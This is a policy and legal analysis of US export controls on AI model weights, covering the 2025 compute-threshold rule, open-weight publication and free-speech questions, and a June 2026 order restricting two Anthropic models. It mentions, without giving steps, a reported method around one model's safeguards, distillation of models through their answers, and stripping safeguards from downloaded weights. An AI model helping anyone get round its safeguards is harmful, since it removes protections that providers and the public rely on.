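Exporting controlled weights required a license for every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. A license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) removed most of this burden for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies. Twelve of these allies were European, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The companies could receive weights without a license anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, if they stored them securely.

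The exception depended more on where a company had its headquarters than on where it kept its servers. An American company could keep its weights in its own data center in India, but an Indian company could not use the exception even for an office in London. It would have to apply for a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. BIS defended this policy by arguing that even one leak could be permanent, since anyone with a stolen copy can make more and send them anywhere.

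The rule required weights to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The data center needed windowless server areas and either guards at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that led to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and could be extracted in six months at about 51 kilobytes per second, so many ordinary connections would have needed such an interface. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these standards.

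The rule was much more lenient about employees. BIS exempted permanent staff of companies based in the United States or the 18 allies from the new license requirement for deemed exports. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company could have kept working with its weights. Leading companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule would have disrupted their work. But with the exemption, protecting the weights depended largely on each company's own security.

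BIS also imposed no new restrictions on hosted access to models, whether through applications or through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send prompts to a model. The developer in Shanghai could not get the weights of a leading American model, but American law would still let it use the model if the provider agreed. The services clause of the ENFORCE Act might have let BIS restrict that use too.

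### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

BIS wanted to control models that could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. It used training compute as a "reasonable proxy" because, for a given model design, more compute generally produces a better model. Developers also choose a compute budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a license. They could not have been sure of this under the bill's "serious risk" test.

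BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. Models below the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS controlled weights in particular because a person who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, which a provider of hosted access can keep in place.

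The measure is rough, though. When developers do not publish enough detail to calculate compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two models with the same scores can therefore fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold.

Better methods also let developers train capable models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released three weeks before the rule, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer reported training it on about 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule's formula that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the threshold, yet the model competed with leading American models on many benchmarks. BIS's partial answer was that it was trying to control only the most advanced models, and that the companies with the most compute can use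 efficient methods too. This supports using the threshold to find the strongest models at a given time, but gives less support for using a fixed number to measure danger, because a model below 10^26 operations in 2027 may be able to do what worried BIS about models above it in 2025.

The rule only partly addressed distillation. Its provision on synthetic data covered an American company that distilled its own closed model. Using several source models would not have fully avoided the provision, because the developer still had to count the operations used to train the largest one. But a foreign company could collect answers through an API without receiving any weights. It would have no export license to apply for, and it probably would not know how many operations had gone into training the American model. Controlling weights cannot prevent this copying, so providers have to detect it or the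 government has to restrict hosted access.

The threshold also ignored the computing power a model uses to answer customers after training. The rule did count the further training that teaches a model to reason, and probably the practice answers the model generates along the way. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, so they can perform better than their training compute alone would suggest. For this reason, Epoch AI does not estimate these models' training compute from their scores. The chip controls help somewhat with this gap, since a foreign company that obtained the weights would still need a lot of chips to run the model this way for many users.

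BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would be closer to the government's concern, but it would require agreement on the tests, and developers would not know the results until late in training. It seems more sensible to use compute to select models for testing, then use the results to decide which need a license.

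### How many models have passed the threshold?

No publicly known model had clearly exceeded 10^26 training operations when BIS issued the rule. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. It also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls that estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

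In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures leave out new versions made by further training an existing model, so more sets of weights than this would have needed a license.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's main projection assumed 18 percent annual growth. But it also found that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the largest training runs kept to that rate after Grok-3, they would have reached about 1.5 × 10^27 operations by early 2026, 15 times the threshold. Developers also increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers used in the formula,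 according to the report. Outsiders therefore cannot make an exact count for 2026, though companies know the figures for their own models and BIS could demand them.

The growing number of covered models would have made the rule harder to administer. BIS expected the whole rule, including its chip controls, to produce about 800 additional submissions. A threshold that initially covered one or two models would soon have covered most major releases from the leading companies, including some much less capable than the best models. BIS would have had to raise the threshold regularly, because the exemption for weaker closed models would not reliably have had the same effect.

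### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, and that BIS planned to publish a formal notice and later a replacement. The decision came amid protests from industry and American allies and partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

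The formal notice took another 18 months. Until then ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations, although BIS had said it would not apply the control. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had only put earlier BIS guidance into law. When Commerce decided in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, it sent the company an is-informed letter instead of reviving the general control.

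The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the code on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centers. BIS confirmed in the rule that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but it kept a few of its chip provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

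No entry on the Commerce Control List now covers model weights as a class, whatever the model's size or ability. Closed weights therefore appear to be EAR99 again, and the main limits on exporting them are those that applied before 2025: the Entity List, end-use controls, embargoes and is-informed letters. A foreign company's weights no longer fall under the EAR just because it trained them on controlled chips.

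## What weight controls would mean for open-weight release

The 2025 rule did not control open-weight models because the EAR do not apply to published software and technology, which anyone can get. The text of the ENFORCE Act had no such exclusion. If Congress or BIS tries again to control weights, the future of open release will depend largely on whether the exclusion for published material stays in place.

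### What counts as published

Under the current text of *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, unclassified technology or software counts as published, and so falls outside the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences, and public websites. A manuscript, algorithm or computer-readable dataset also qualifies if its author sends it to journal editors, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, and intends it to become public if they accept it.

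When a developer posts weights on a public website, people in Shanghai may download them within minutes. Each of those downloads would ordinarily be an export because it sends a file out of the country. But BIS can require licenses under the EAR only for items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. It is less clear whether the first upload needs a license, because the weights are still secret at that moment and the server may be abroad. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) answered the same question for scientific papers. A scientist could send a paper to a foreign journal without a license because the planned publication would make the results public.

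The exclusion has two exceptions. One is published encryption software, which stays under the EAR unless its source code is also public and meets further conditions. Under those conditions, a developer now has nothing to file for source code that uses standard encryption, but must e-mail the web address to BIS and the National Security Agency if the encryption is nonstandard.

The other exception covers files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. These files stay under the EAR even if they are on the open internet. This is the closest precedent for weights, because BIS singled out these files for being directly usable by a machine.

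### Could BIS take weights out of the exclusion?

The exclusion is BIS's own regulation, and BIS has narrowed it before without new legislation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contains only the encryption exception; BIS added the firearms exception in January 2020. BIS could add a paragraph on weights the same way. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment on rules and from most ordinary court review, so opponents would have few procedural grounds for stopping such a change.

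Such a paragraph could have a large effect even without a new ECCN. Published weights would become EAR99, so most exports of them would still need no license. But anyone can download public weights, including people in Cuba and North Korea and companies on the Entity List, many of which cannot receive even EAR99 software without a license. A developer could hardly claim not to know that. Unless BIS provided otherwise, many companies would probably stop posting weights.

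The main statutory obstacle to controlling open weights is a provision of ECRA in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021). It bars BIS from controlling any item that the President cannot regulate because of the exceptions in IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law. One of those exceptions protects "informational materials" in any format. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, whose videos they considered informational materials. A developer could argue that weights are informational materials too.

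The government would answer that weights are software or technical data, and that the Treasury Department's Iran sanctions rules do not exempt software subject to the EAR. It could also argue that IEEPA does not protect material covered by certain other export controls, but a court would first have to decide what IEEPA's outdated citation to those controls now means.

The ENFORCE Act would have settled this question in the government's favor by updating the citation. BIS can probably remove weights from the exclusion by rule, but doing so would be much safer legally if Congress authorized it.

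### Three ways to release a model

If an American developer posts a model's weights under a license that lets anyone copy, change and share them, the weights count as published, and the developer needs no export license even if it expects a Chinese military laboratory to download them. The exclusion covers only what is public, so if the laboratory asked for private help adapting the model, any unpublished know-how would be subject to the EAR, and the US-person controls might apply to the help itself.

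Many open-weight models come with license conditions. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, have banned a list of harmful uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. The exclusion tests whether dissemination is restricted, so limits on use should not matter if anyone may pass the file on. Llama users who share the file must also include the license, which is a kind of condition on dissemination. But many ordinary open-source licenses have similar terms, and the software industry has long treated such software as published.

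In February 2023 Meta released the first LLaMA model for research only, giving the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. The weights were not public until somebody leaked them about a week later, and the regulation does not specify whether a leak counts as publication.

A developer that sends weights to a few foreign partners is exporting an unpublished item. It usually needs no license, because no ECCN covers weights, but BIS can impose a license requirement immediately with an is-informed letter. Commerce cited ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies as one ground for its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

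The exclusion might still protect a limited release that is a step toward an open one. A developer that sends weights to outside researchers for testing and plans to publish the weights afterward could argue that it is submitting them to people doing fundamental research. This argument would not help a company that plans to keep its model closed.

### The ACLU letter and McCaul's assurance

The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on May 21, 2024, the day before it voted on the ENFORCE Act. They argued that putting a model online makes it available abroad, so a power to license exports of AI systems would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication".

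A license requirement would in effect ban open-weight release, because a company can only apply for a license, or comply with one, if it knows who will receive the item. An essay in Just Security notes that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access.

The four groups doubted that the published exclusion would protect every kind of release they valued, since some developers limit a model to research, prohibit harmful uses or offer it only through an API. Researchers and journalists use open models to test how AI systems treat different demographic groups, and the four groups feared that controls would hamper this work. They asked Congress to instruct BIS, in the bill or in a committee report, to ensure that the exclusion accommodated open AI systems.

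The next day, McCaul assured the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would not affect open-source models, without mentioning the letter. His assurance was no substitute for the instruction the groups wanted, because BIS would have had to follow the bill's text.

The groups read the bill correctly, but keeping the exclusion, as they wanted, might not have protected open-weight releases. In AGORA's *ENFORCE Act*, the licensing clause for Americans extends to items "not subject to control under this subchapter", which fairly describes published weights. BIS could have kept the exclusion and still required Americans to get a license before posting a covered model. Exempting published models from that clause would have protected these releases better.

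McCaul may well have been right about what BIS would do. Eight months later, it left published weights out of its own control.

### Are weights speech?

The groups also warned that the bill might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They cited litigation from the 1990s, when the government required a license to post encryption programs online.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel in California ruled 2–1 in his favor. The majority held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that requiring a license to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

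Courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and the *Bernstein* panel found hardly any in the export licensing rules. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought publication would conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had no firm deadline for deciding some applications, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something. Even the majority limited its ruling to source code and took no position on object code. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

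The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to give evidence of real harm and show that its rule served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricted no more speech than necessary. By then BIS had relaxed the encryption rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones had been valid.

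Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Weights also come from a training program that adjusts them billions of times, not from a person writing line by line, and even the developer cannot say what most of them do. In this respect they resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel took no position. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

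Weights carry some information between people, though. Researchers publish them so others can repeat an experiment, and people who study how models work examine them directly. Open releases usually include source code too, and the ACLU and its co-signers pointed out that the ENFORCE Act covered the whole system. BIS could avoid that problem by controlling only the weights, as it did in 2025.

Some lawyers claim much more protection for AI. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Barthold is writing about model outputs, but one could see the weights as a record of those choices. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure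 speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

On the other side, Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that speech needs a protected speaker, and that an AI system is not one. AI outputs would then get only the weaker protection courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. More directly relevant to exports, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on sending weights addresses what they do, not what they express, and that courts have upheld such limits even for source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for instance, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

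*Corley* suggests that a narrow control on weights could survive even if weights are speech, provided the government had good evidence of harm. The ACLU and its co-signers reasonably objected in 2024 that they knew of no evidence beyond speculation that AI appreciably increased the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the government would have more evidence to offer a court, at least about cyberattacks.

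It is unclear whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections anyway, and suggests not waiting for the courts to settle the question.

The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short fixed period, a court must be able to rule promptly on any refusal, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Later cases also require definite standards. ECRA falls well short because its 30-day target for licenses only expresses Congress's view of what should happen, and the act exempts BIS from most court review. The ENFORCE Act would have fixed neither problem, and a court that followed the reasoning in *Bernstein* could have objected to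 it on the same grounds.

These safeguards would burden the government, which can need months to test a model for knowledge of weapons and may not want to show a judge classified evidence. It could also argue that a mistake is permanent, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. That is a strong reason to review a dangerous model before its release, but a weak one for letting the review go on indefinitely. Vagle's approach seems a sensible precaution, because courts could strike down a system without safeguards if they decide that weights are speech, while the government would lose only some speed and secrecy by including safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

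### What controls can do once weights are public

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints". Several chokepoints are possible, but most can be bypassed.

Once a model's weights are published, chips are the most obvious thing left to control, because nobody can run the model without them. Just holding an 800-gigabyte model in memory takes at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes each, or five if the user compresses it to half its size. A criminal group could rent or smuggle that many, so chip controls will not keep the model from a small, determined user. But a company that wants to serve millions of customers needs thousands of chips, and export controls can limit how widely a foreign company offers the model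 by making those chips slow and expensive to get.

The government could also try to control what a model tells its users. Another essay in Just Security argues that the EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to make a controlled item, whether a person or an AI system produced it. A missile guidance schematic would be just as dangerous from either source. A control on such answers could work for hosted models, but not for downloaded weights, whose safeguards the user can remove.

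Washington can punish foreign developers too. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren wrote that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that the misconduct the government described was fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, not publishing weights. This objection fits Khawam's argument well, because API providers and chip sellers had a chance to stop the misconduct, while nobody has a comparable chance once the finished model is online.

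BIS can act most surely before publication, while the weights are still subject to the EAR. It could send an is-informed letter to a developer that has announced an open release but not yet posted the file. The developer might reply that posting makes the weights public and so needs no license, as the old guidance on scientific papers suggests. BIS would have to amend the exclusion for published information to be confident of winning that argument.

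Export law is poorly suited to controlling open-weight releases because a file on a public website is as easy to download in Shanghai as in Ohio. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. A domestic safety law could require this for every release and would also address misuse by Americans, which export controls barely cover.

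### What would restricting American releases deny anyone?

Chinese companies already release open-weight models close to the American frontier. According to an essay in Lawfare, one such model, Kimi K3, came within one generation of the best American models in 2026.

A developer in Shanghai who lost access to American open-weight models could turn to Kimi K3. Restricting American models that are no better would therefore deny Chinese developers very little. BIS accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Congress's policy statement in ECRA likewise warns that controls imposed by one country are generally less effective when foreign sources widely offer the same items.

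The restrictions would probably cause American companies to lose users in other countries. Chinese open models accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to another essay in Lawfare. Curbs on American open releases would push the world further toward Chinese ones, according to a third essay, in Just Security.

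Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter in July 2026 against broad restrictions on open models, as Lawfare reports. OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). The signers are not neutral; Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the people who run these models.

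Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, a claim that Truth on the Market disputes. Ball's argument has some logic, since a company will struggle to recover billions of dollars if a free substitute soon appears. But Chinese companies could keep offering free substitutes, so restricting only American releases would do little to revive investment.

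The case for control is much stronger for a model at the frontier. If an American company published weights as good as those of the best closed models, every Chinese lab could close the remaining gap by downloading them. The release would also give hackers a model that no provider could monitor or switch off. But controls on American open models would deny people much more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, because the American models might then be the best that most of the world could download. Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

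BIS could allow for both possibilities by requiring a license only for weights that are clearly more dangerous than any already available for download from any country. BIS would have to test what the models can do, because outsiders cannot easily check how much computing power a Chinese developer used. This rule would also be easier to defend in court, where the government would struggle to show that requiring a license prevents real harm if an equally capable Chinese model is free online. At present it would affect few American releases, since the companies with the strongest models mostly do not release their weights.

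## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells hosted access to them. In June 2026 Commerce required an export license for two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for people who only used them over the internet. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available). The order lasted 18 days and reopened the question of whether a company exports software when it lets a foreigner use it on an American server, which BIS had seemed to answer in 2014.

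### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fable 5 had safeguards against such use and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

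Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a license to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. Most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents count as foreign persons, so the requirement covered releases to a French student in Boston or to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

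Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many people who use its models never log in to an Anthropic service. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies build the models into sales platforms and coding tools that send prompts automatically, so a request from an American customer may come from one of its foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

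On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was due to return to public use the next day, as Addington reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

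Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. It gave no criteria for that decision and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

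### The security concern

The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, told it about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

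Anthropic replied that Commerce had given it no written details. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic admitted that no company could yet prevent every bypass, but argued that if the government recalled models over narrow bypasses, companies would have to stop releasing new models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated.

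Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because Commerce never published its evidence. The government reportedly decided not to restrict other models with similar abilities, which gives Anthropic's account some support. But Anthropic changed its safeguards before the controls ended. According to Spencer Fane, a new filter blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, and Commerce's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

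Even if the danger was serious, an export control was an odd way to address it. The order barred a foreign security engineer in California from using Fable 5 to protect an American hospital but left American criminals legally free to use it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

Some observers also suspected a political motive. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) traces the conflict to a dispute over military uses of Claude. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and won against one designation in August but lost against another in September.

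Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the June order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). His account may be true, but it would be easier to believe if Commerce had published a standard and applied it to every company.

### The legal grounds in the letter

Commerce cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA's section 1758 on emerging and foundational technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

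Section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies and lists telling a company that it needs a license as an example, so the form of control Commerce chose was permissible. But the technology must first have gone through the section 1758 identification process, which includes a public comment period. Four House members asked Lutnick in a letter whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

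In July, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because BIS does not handle is-informed letters the way it handles license applications. That fairly describes is-informed letters in general, but it is a weak defense of this letter's first ground, because Section 4817 lets Commerce control technologies that the agencies have already identified. If the agencies never identified these models, or a category that includes them, Commerce could not properly rely on that section.

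Section 744.22(b) does not have this problem. It lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain or use it. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk.

The difficulty is that the letter covered every foreign person in every country, although the regulation is about a short list of governments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has usually used is-informed letters to restrict chip exports to specific buyers in China. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

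Commerce could argue that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade because spies use false names and foreign accounts. That is a reasonable argument about anonymous accounts opened with a credit card, but it does not justify barring employees whom Anthropic had already hired and could identify. Commerce exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 fell under the published exclusion because anyone could use it, a possibility that the Harvard Law Review essay raises. Commerce would have trouble replying that the public never received the weights without hurting its own case. If access to a model releases nothing, then users abroad received no controlled item. If access does release the model, then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the whole public, much like a journal that sells subscriptions to anyone. Commerce's best reply would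 be that the exclusion requires users to be free to pass the model on, which Fable's users could not do. The argument would not have helped with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, and a server in Virginia runs the model and sends back an answer. Whether Anthropic has exported something depends on whether we consider the weights, the answer, or the service of running the model.

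Sending the weights to Toronto would be an export, but they stay in Virginia while the programmer uses them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but notes that a control on them would affect foreign employees who can open the files, not ordinary users. Those employees may be the researchers Anthropic needs to fix a security problem. The control would also apply to servers abroad. If Anthropic runs a model in a data center in Ireland, it has already sent the weights out of the country, so it would need a license for that transfer even if it needed none to answer prompts.

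The answer does cross the border, so it could well be an export of technology if the programmer asked for the design of a controlled missile part and got a correct design that had not been published. BIS left this possibility open in its 2014 opinion on hosted software.

Rozenshtein suggests that answers helpful for cyberattacks could qualify too, since the EAR cover some equipment and software used in such attacks. But most answers, such as a corrected spreadsheet formula or a summary of a public report, are either not controlled technology or can go to Toronto without a license. A rule based on outputs would therefore lead a company to block particular kinds of answers, which Fable's safeguards already tried to do. Commerce instead required a license for the models themselves, before anyone knew what users would ask, and did not identify any controlled outputs in its letter.

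The order depended mainly on the service. The argument for treating the service as an export is that it gives the user what matters. A foreign intelligence officer who wants to break into a power company needs a working attack and has no use for the model weights. ECRA's definition of "export" is also open-ended, and BIS wrote its old opinions on cloud computing for specific companies selling much less dangerous software. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, so controlling a service is not new to American law.

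Commerce could also cite distillation. If a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, then access to the answers may, over time, amount to access to the model. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs copy models this way.

The regulations still support the opposing view. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce relied on the EAR's definitions, which are narrower than ECRA's. Under those definitions, an export requires sending or taking an item abroad, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. Running the model for the programmer in Toronto does neither, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions support the same conclusion. Commerce might be able to use ECRA's wider wording, but it would have to amend its regulations first.

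The distillation argument also proves less than Commerce would need. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distilling a model to recovering source code from object code, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. The EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious copying does not count as a release. Distillation also takes enormous numbers of prompts. The programmer in Toronto is not extracting technology, though a company that sends millions of prompts to train a rival model might plausibly be doing so.

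Treasury's example does not help much either, because its sanctions rest on IEEPA, a different statute with its own protection for informational materials. Commerce would have done better to use ECRA's US-person controls, which can cover services even when nobody exports an item. The department could have required a license to serve Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and perhaps told Anthropic which customers to refuse. This approach would have been easier to defend in court, though it would not have supported a ban on every foreign person.

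Under the existing regulations, hosted access to a model is not an export, although an occasional answer from the model may be. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A week later Commerce withdrew the order, which gave the court less reason to rule on it.

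### Did Commerce already have the ENFORCE Act's power?

In practice, Commerce hardly needed the bill. It got an American company to withdraw its most powerful models the same evening by sending one letter. Ignoring such a letter risks criminal penalties, and few companies would take that risk to test a legal theory.

The bill would still have strengthened Commerce's legal position, mainly through its services clause, which could have covered hosted access whether or not that access counted as an export. Commerce also would not have needed to mention military intelligence. The bill's interim definition would probably have covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the start, even if nobody had found a way around the safeguards.

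But under the bill, a company in Anthropic's position would have faced a stronger legal case and had the same few remedies.

The 2025 rule on closed weights shows how a more careful process can limit disruption. It did not restrict hosted access or the companies' permanent foreign staff. The June order restricted both, which caused most of the disruption. But a government that discovers a serious threat cannot wait through months of public comment on a rule. Congress could let Commerce act immediately but make its order lapse after a few weeks unless Commerce explained the evidence and gave the company a chance to respond.

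Commerce also gained influence over releases that it had not formally restricted. On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes a White House official as insisting that "no such permission is required or granted".

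In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler was more direct this time, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies are less free to refuse voluntary testing when the agency that runs the tests belongs to a department that can take a product off the market overnight.

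### What members of Congress proposed

Members of both parties objected, mostly to how Commerce had acted. In the House letter of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence and standards Commerce had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

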